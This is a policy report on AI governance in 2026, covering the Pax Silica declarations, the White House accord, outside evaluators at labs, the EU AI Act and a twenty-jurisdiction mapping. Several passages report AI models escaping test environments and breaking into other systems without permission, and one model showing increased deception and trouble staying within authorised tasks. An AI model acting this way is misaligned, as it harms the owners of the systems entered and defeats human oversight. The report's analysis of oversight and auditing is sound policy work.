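The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June, while the order against Anthropic's models was still in force. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) gives more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business as reasons. The Commission had complained about dependence on the United States, but evidently saw no conflict in joining an American group. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Euronews report that the French described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

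At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity". A country could sign it without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

The third text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, has far fewer signatories. They are the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection. One is sensitive technology, which includes software, materials and know-how as well as chips. The other is critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups:

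- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for those supply chains
- AI security and resilience

*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, cited a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days. Some EU members feared that the American wording was too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. No later signature had been publicly confirmed by early December. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted nine partners on 25 November.

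| Text | Signatories | What it contains on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | "Trustworthy systems" are essential, with no definition |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Support for "pro-innovation" regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of technology and infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control |

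### Who decides, and what members get

None of the three texts creates a legal duty. The Commission has called the founding declaration a political statement, and its signatories only "recognize", "encourage" and "endeavor". The San Francisco Declaration is more specific, but Guancha points out that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. A member that ignored all three texts would risk only Washington's displeasure.

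Washington also sets most of the agenda. The State Department calls the summits, and Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, announces the projects and new members. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's paper for the research institute ORF America, describes a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which the United States combines the common declaration with separate agreements for each partner. Bean thinks this flexibility lets Washington draw on what each country does best.

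The arrangement also makes it harder for the partners to act together. Pax Silica includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose chipmaking equipment and memory chips give them leverage over American companies. If these three negotiated as a bloc, they could ask for substantial concessions in return, such as guaranteed access to frontier models. In bilateral talks, each has only its own part of the supply chain to bargain with. The working groups might change this if members get to lead them. Helberg told the Hudson Institute in January that such groups would draw on each partner's expertise, but that wouldn't by itself give the partners a vote.

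Members have made modest gains so far. In the founding declaration they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they do not guarantee that access. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by the summer. Qatar's chips came through a bilateral agreement with the Commerce Department.

The money is also small or uncertain. On 26 March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. The biggest American technology companies were expected to spend that much on computing clusters every three or four hours in 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The fund is also supposed to attract money from private investors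 and sovereign wealth funds, and Bean names SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala as proposed investors.

The most developed project is a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would let approved shippers of AI equipment through customs faster. The department offered up to $50 million for it in August and gave applicants eight days to apply. (Bean's figure of $50 billion looks like a mistake.) Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence of an award by mid-November. If it works, the system will also collect detailed data on other countries' trade, and the members have not said publicly who will have access to the data.

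The benefits are already in dispute in the Philippines, whose government has joined Pax Silica and plans an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people protested against it in November. They evidently didn't feel that their government's seat at the summit gave them a say.

China objects to the group for different reasons. Its foreign ministry said on 16 November that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed circles. Pax Silica is selective, but it more than tripled in size in eight months, and one of its members, Kazakhstan, also belongs to China's new AI organisation.

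### Supply chains are not model safety

Pax Silica does little to regulate dangerous models. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions "frontier foundation models" once, between software platforms and network infrastructure in a list of technologies on which the signatories might work together. It does not mention tests before release, incident reporting or duties for developers.

The San Francisco Declaration deals with security, but mainly with keeping technology away from hostile states. Its signatories want to prevent losses such as spies stealing a model's weights from a data centre in Japan, but the declaration would be of little help if a paying customer in Osaka used the same model to design a pathogen. The working group on AI security and resilience could take up such misuse, though its members have announced no plan to. Five days before the San Francisco Declaration, other diplomats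 had at least addressed the subject in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories acknowledge that the risks of frontier models cross borders and that no state or company can manage them all alone.

The June statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is the only one of the three Pax Silica texts that is directly about how to regulate AI, and it leans towards lighter rules. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and expand "secure and trusted" AI. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex, summarised this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That is a little stronger than the text, which would not stop a signatory from passing a demanding safety law, although American officials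 could quote the statement to a government that passed one.

At the June summit, Helberg said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. He said the administration thought about the dangers in practical terms, as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. He defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, to keep attackers from using them against America's partners.

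Those partners had no part in that approach. When India signed the founding declaration in New Delhi in February, Helberg said the members were saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). He presumably meant China. The June order came less than four months later, and membership gave India no right to advance notice, an exemption or an appeal.

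## The commitments American AI companies made to the White House

Pax Silica leaves the safety of models mostly to the companies that build them and to the US government. On 29 September 2026, six American companies made safety promises to that government in a one-page document, not counting the signatures. The document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. President Trump signed it alongside executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX).

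### An accord drafted in about a week

The companies largely wrote their own rules. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner the week before. He then reportedly drafted it himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting on 29 September but didn't sign, although many foreign customers reach American models through their cloud services.

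The signatories had reason to hurry, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other people's systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord, which made self-regulation official, as Washington's response to these failures.

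The accord had no deadlines at first. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its purposes is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). On 3 December the task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates.

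| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use | A plan by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
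| An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that faults are fixed | The company "will aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

If a model might help somebody make a pathogen, the developer has to test for this and keep monitoring the model once it is in use. A separate group of employees checks that the tests took place and that any problems were dealt with. Someone outside the company then assesses the whole arrangement, and a few directors read everyone's reports.

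The accord asks outside auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower job than it sounds. If a company's pathogen test is too easy, an auditor can still truthfully report that the company ran it properly. Each company hires its own auditor, a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting standards that other people wrote, and a regulator can punish them for bad work.

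### If a company breaks a promise

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its commitments would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The June order gives every developer reason to take that anger seriously, but Washington could use export law even against a company that had kept every promise.

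Other American laws might give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, so a large developer that copied the accord's promises into its framework would make them enforceable in California. The fine would hardly affect OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

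The signatories agreed in the accord that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Amodei signed but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### What became of the 2023 promises

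In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders test models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. In October 2023 President Biden made part of this compulsory by ordering developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

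The commitments outlasted the order, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still lists them among the "building blocks" of an American safety system. It is harder to establish whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept that commitment, since it may have protected its weights well without disclosing how.

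Other countries did better in one respect in 2023, since Biden's officials said they had consulted twenty governments about the commitments, including those of Australia, Japan, Kenya and Nigeria. There is no public sign that Trump's officials did the same in 2026, and a week would have left them little time. The administration had also stated its general view in February, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke at the AI summit in India about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios attended the December meeting that set the deadlines.

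### The model that OpenAI held back

The day before the signing, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

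As far as is publicly known, no government told OpenAI to do this. An outside regulator would have had to learn that the model existed, get access and run its own tests, while OpenAI already had the results and could act on them at once. The delay protected foreigners as much as Americans, because OpenAI sells much the same models in most countries. OpenAI gave something up by delaying, which counts against the more cynical view of the companies' interests. But it also had selfish reasons, since another incident would have damaged its reputation just as it was trying to raise at least $30 billion.

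The next day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside OpenAI had foreseen the problem in both cases, but the executives acted on the warning only once. The companies' superior knowledge is a good reason to involve them in making rules, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone, because the people who know about a fault may not be the ones who decide what to do about it.

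The companies' knowledge also has limits. OpenAI writes that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence that no private company can match. A government laboratory may be better than a developer at judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, even though the developer knows best what its model will do.

### Outsiders inside the companies

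Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond the accord by giving some outsiders regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, would have access much like that of employees. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company on an agreed range of questions.

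| Outsiders | What they may see | What the company may do to their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Restrict publication more than it can for METR |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
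| Auditors under the White House accord | Left to each company | Left to each company |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for a government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. A bank that dislikes the examiners' conclusions can't redact them or ask the examiners to leave.

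METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is a good test of how much this kind of access can achieve. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if there is a clear way to check success, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

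A change of pace on this scale would matter to any government trying to plan. In an invented example, the length of the longest task a model can handle has been doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. If it doubled every two months instead, it would grow 64-fold, and a law drafted around this year's models would be out of date much sooner. Automated research is also one of the dangers for which Amodei wants compulsory tests.

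METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic knew more than any outsider when it wrote that report, so this finding supports letting outsiders check. On 10 November the company told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Whether METR's work influenced the decision is not public.

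The public can read METR's estimate but cannot properly check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because if the evidence showed how to make research go twice as fast, publishing it would help every rival laboratory, including those with weaker safeguards. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive counted.

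The need to keep information from competitors doesn't explain why friendly governments should be left out. A large international bank's home supervisor shares confidential findings with its counterparts in other countries where the bank does business, through groups known as supervisory colleges. No similar arrangement exists for frontier AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models by agreement with the companies, but no foreign regulator is publicly known to have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

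### What people outside the United States gain

Foreigners mainly gain a safer product. A control that stops a model from breaking into American computers will also stop it from breaking into foreign ones. The accord covers training as well as use, which is valuable because models can do harm before they are sold, as the recent escapes from test environments showed. Foreigners can also read METR's reports, and it is useful to know that progress has roughly doubled in speed, even without the evidence.

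The accord's four layers of control give foreign governments no rights. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's directors, and the accord does not provide for a Canadian or Indian regulator to see the findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but foreign governments have no place at those meetings and no procedure for making a complaint.

The government's other arrangement with the companies is even harder to examine from abroad. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models and kept the text private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of American campaigners, asked Trump to publish the framework. A foreign ministry whose hospitals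 use the models couldn't find out what American officials were checking or what they would overlook.

The accord gives ordinary Americans no right to complain either, but they can vote against the politicians who accepted self-regulation or press their state's attorney general to act. The nearest equivalent for a foreigner is probably a complaint to the FTC. A 2006 law allows the FTC to act for victims abroad if enough of the conduct took place in the United States, but the commission chooses its own cases and doesn't resolve individual complaints. Its chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so he may be reluctant to treat a broken promise as deception.

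No government appears to have formally protested the accord, understandably, since the promises take nothing away from foreign users, whereas the June order took away a product. A government would also look odd if it objected to a safety audit because it hadn't helped design it.

Large foreign customers may be able to get more information than their governments can. Businesses that buy cloud services routinely ask to see an independent auditor's report on the supplier's security, under a confidentiality agreement. A Japanese bank could ask OpenAI for the accord's audit on the same terms, and take its business elsewhere if the company refused. A small clinic lacks that bargaining power, so it has to trust the developer unless its government can compel more disclosure, as the European Union is trying to do.

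## The EU AI Act and the laws of countries without frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act, which EU governments and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, lets officials demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine them, whether or not the developers agree. The Act binds any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American officials had no vote on the Act, just as European officials had none on the June order.

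### What the Act requires

Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and it sets strict requirements for the uses it classes as "high-risk". A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them.

| Type of model | What its developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
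| A model with "systemic risk" | All of the above, and also test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

A developer whose model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model doesn't carry systemic risk. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk, so a large Chinese open-weight model can be subject to all the duties.

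The developer runs the tests itself, and no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. In this respect the Act is milder than the American scheme Amodei proposes. But the Commission's AI Office can afterwards demand information, examine the model and order changes, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

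These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market got two years to comply (*European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice*, on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act requires developers to test models for systemic risk but gives little detail on how. The Commission therefore published a Code of Practice in July 2025, after nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting it. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which Yoshua Bengio helped to write, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

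A developer that follows the safety chapter first sets out how much risk it will accept. It then looks for dangers in each model, which must include loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and holds the model back if it isn't. It reports all this to the AI Office. It must also report later incidents, within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

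Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the White House accord.

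Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official European standard creates a formal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone, so its most detailed safety rules for frontier models apply only to companies that chose to accept them.

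### Delays and American pressure

The EU has postponed much of the Act, but not the chapter on general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented.

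The American government had pressed for lighter rules. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft Code, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* examines whether American deregulation was leading Europe to loosen its own rules.

European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 dozens of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the new Commission had already promised to simplify regulation. The pattern of delays is also evidence against the idea that Washington dictated them, because American frontier developers would have gained most from a delay to the chapter on models, which took effect on time.

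### The first four months of enforcement

In July, before the AI Office got its powers, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so he may have meant that the notice came too late. When the Office's powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

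On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The requests covered cyber security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents some of the developers, and he found the Office very cooperative before August.

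In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By November officials were asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). As of early December the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or restricted a model.

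The Commission may not have the legal power to punish the escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers a break-in during a test. The Commission could answer that the exemption protects laboratory experiments, not attacks on other companies, and that a developer's failure to contain one model is evidence about how it manages the risks of the models it already sells in Europe. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has considered them.

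Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. They also want officials to be able to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Verifying those reports would take many more people than the evaluation unit had in July.

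### Whether American developers follow European rules everywhere

A European law can protect people outside Europe if companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, and she also used the term for other governments copying EU laws. Companies that already follow EU rules have a reason to encourage this copying, because their competitors at home would then have to follow the same rules.

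Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied the draft AI Act before ChatGPT was released and tentatively expected both kinds of effect from parts of the law. They thought large American companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply European rules more widely. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect.

For frontier models, the Act's effect outside Europe depends largely on whether a developer can comply in Europe alone. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) compares the Act with the EU's data-protection law. To comply with that law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. An AI model, by contrast, can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies. A developer can give European customers a full risk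 assessment and others only the minimum, and the second set of documents costs little because the expensive work of building the model is already done.

Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that the safety measures in the Code apply to the model itself. Suppose the EU required documents that cost €5 million to prepare and a change in training that cost €50 million. The developer could send the documents only to Brussels, but training a separate European model might cost far more than €50 million. It would probably make the change in a single model for all markets, so users in Brazil would get the safer model too.

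The two arguments differ less than they appear to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if European rules eventually require changes to the models themselves. When a developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the findings apply wherever people use the model, but a government such as Kenya's may never see them.

Even a rule about the model doesn't guarantee a worldwide effect. A developer can add a filter for European users only, or withhold the model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with the versions of Llama that could process images. But developers sometimes apply a rule everywhere when they don't have to. When Fable 5 returned after the American government's June order, Anthropic applied its new, stricter filter to users everywhere. This is good evidence that the American government can change a frontier model for the whole world, but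 it doesn't show that other governments can.

As far as is publicly known, the EU's rules have not led to a comparable change to a frontier model. The Code may well have had smaller effects, since a developer that writes a safety framework for the EU will probably use it elsewhere. These effects are hard to separate from those of California's Senate Bill 53, which also makes developers publish safety frameworks.

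Governments have not copied the Act widely either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main imitator and finds that only Canada and Brazil were preparing similar frameworks. Crum (2025) concludes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules and learn from the results.

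Where Europe sets the rules for other countries, it is open to the usual complaint about the US government, that it makes rules for people who have no say in them. Switzerland has no vote on the EU AI Act, yet an expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed the country's lack of AI law to its reliance on the Act's reach.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what governments without frontier developers have written into their own rules. Their sample is the EU and nineteen others:

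- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru
- **Africa and the Middle East:** Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

The study covered laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. It included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such models. It excluded defence and national security. The resulting 101 documents contained 382 provisions in four areas.

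| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to look for large-scale dangers | Binding rules in four jurisdictions: South Korea, Brazil, the EU and Australia |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways of noticing a breach | 127 prohibitions, of which 56 per cent don't say who would notice a breach |
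| Serious incident reporting | A duty to tell somebody after serious harm | 27 provisions, and no binding duty on a model developer outside the EU |

The researchers also recorded what was missing, so that readers could tell whether a country had no rules or nobody had looked. They entered a "confirmed absence" in one of the four areas only after searching every type of source with the same list of terms, finding nothing, and showing the results to an outside expert. If they couldn't finish the search, they marked the area as uncertain. There are 205 confirmed absences. South Africa, for example, has nothing in any of the four areas, because the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

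Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while half the jurisdictions have none of their own. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, counting France and Germany, which get theirs partly from EU law. Only the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in every area.

Even these counts overstate how much some countries regulate AI developers. Britain has 44 provisions, twelve of them binding, but none of the twelve puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding rules cover courts, elections and crimes, and its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would bind developers, but none has passed.

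Schwab and colleagues' summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The summary is probably more accurate, because Article 30 calls for companies only to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI certified before they provide it.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute may understand a model better than the 36 people in Brussels do, but it cannot legally require a developer to fix anything.

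The mapping takes its four areas and definitions partly from the EU Act, so the EU was bound to score well, as the paper acknowledges. Each section of a document gets its own record, so a long guideline can produce more records than a short, strict law. A language model helped extract most of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

A document's legal status also doesn't always show whether companies will follow it. The sample includes no binding law from Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there read ministry guidance as "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. Both governments may get more obedience from guidance than others get from statutes, but mostly from banks and suppliers that already depend on them, and not from OpenAI.

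### What South Korea can demand

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing outside Europe to a general law on frontier models. It covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. An American company that offers a chatbot there must tell users they are dealing with AI and label the system's output. A large foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative.

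Korean law also requires developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only to models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could seriously affect people. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to the Korean duties.

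The law's main weakness is its penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is trivial for OpenAI, although South Korea is one of its largest subscription markets and the company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the ministry. The Act also created no channel for reporting serious incidents. When Schwab and colleagues finished their work, officials were consulting on a notice that might partly fill this gap.

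### Leicht's case for governing deployment

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He accepts that a law like the EU's formally regulates only what companies sell. But he argues that if the market is too valuable to leave and a separate model for it is too expensive to build, the law in effect regulates development, and Washington will treat it that way.

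He calls the safety chapter of the Code a very effective tool for carrying out the Act, but doubts that it will survive a serious conflict. Once a rule becomes burdensome, a developer can ask the American government for help, and European governments have to fear retaliation. He says the EU's data-protection law succeeded because officials worked out the details before most politicians were paying attention. Everyone is now paying attention to AI, so another country's rules meet resistance from the start.

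Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it uses up bargaining power that a country needs for its own interests and lets American opponents of AI safety describe safety as a European import. He wants middle powers to prepare for AI's effects on their own territory by defending against criminals who misuse models, developing protective technology, and planning for lost jobs and tax revenue. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) makes a more optimistic case for rules on deployment. It argues that even small states can enforce such rules because deployment happens in many places, and that these states can also cooperate.

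The mapping supports Leicht's description of what governments are able or willing to do. Most of the rules apply to the hospitals, banks, platforms and public agencies that use AI. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already made the change he recommends. Japan, for instance, sets conditions that suppliers must meet to sell generative AI to its ministries, and it needs no authority over the laboratory in California to do so.

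Few countries bind developers, but that doesn't show that the others couldn't. Some may have preferred to attract investment, and others may not have had time to legislate. The mapping also covers only what the documents require, not whether companies obey, whether a rule has changed a model or whether Washington would retaliate. Its document collection ended three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

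Events since then have not settled the matter either. The Commission has questioned two of the most important American developers without any publicly known retaliation, which is weak evidence against Leicht's view. But he predicted trouble when enforcement becomes burdensome, and answering questions is a very small burden for a developer. An order to withdraw a leading model from the EU would test his prediction properly.

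Leicht has also conceded, in *The Awareness Gap*, that foreign rules could have some effect if enough countries adopted them. He writes that widespread regulation that slowed the spread of AI and reduced its revenue would discourage the most ambitious investment, even if the American and Chinese home markets could sustain further progress. He presents this as a desperate move by countries that are losing out rather than a good plan.

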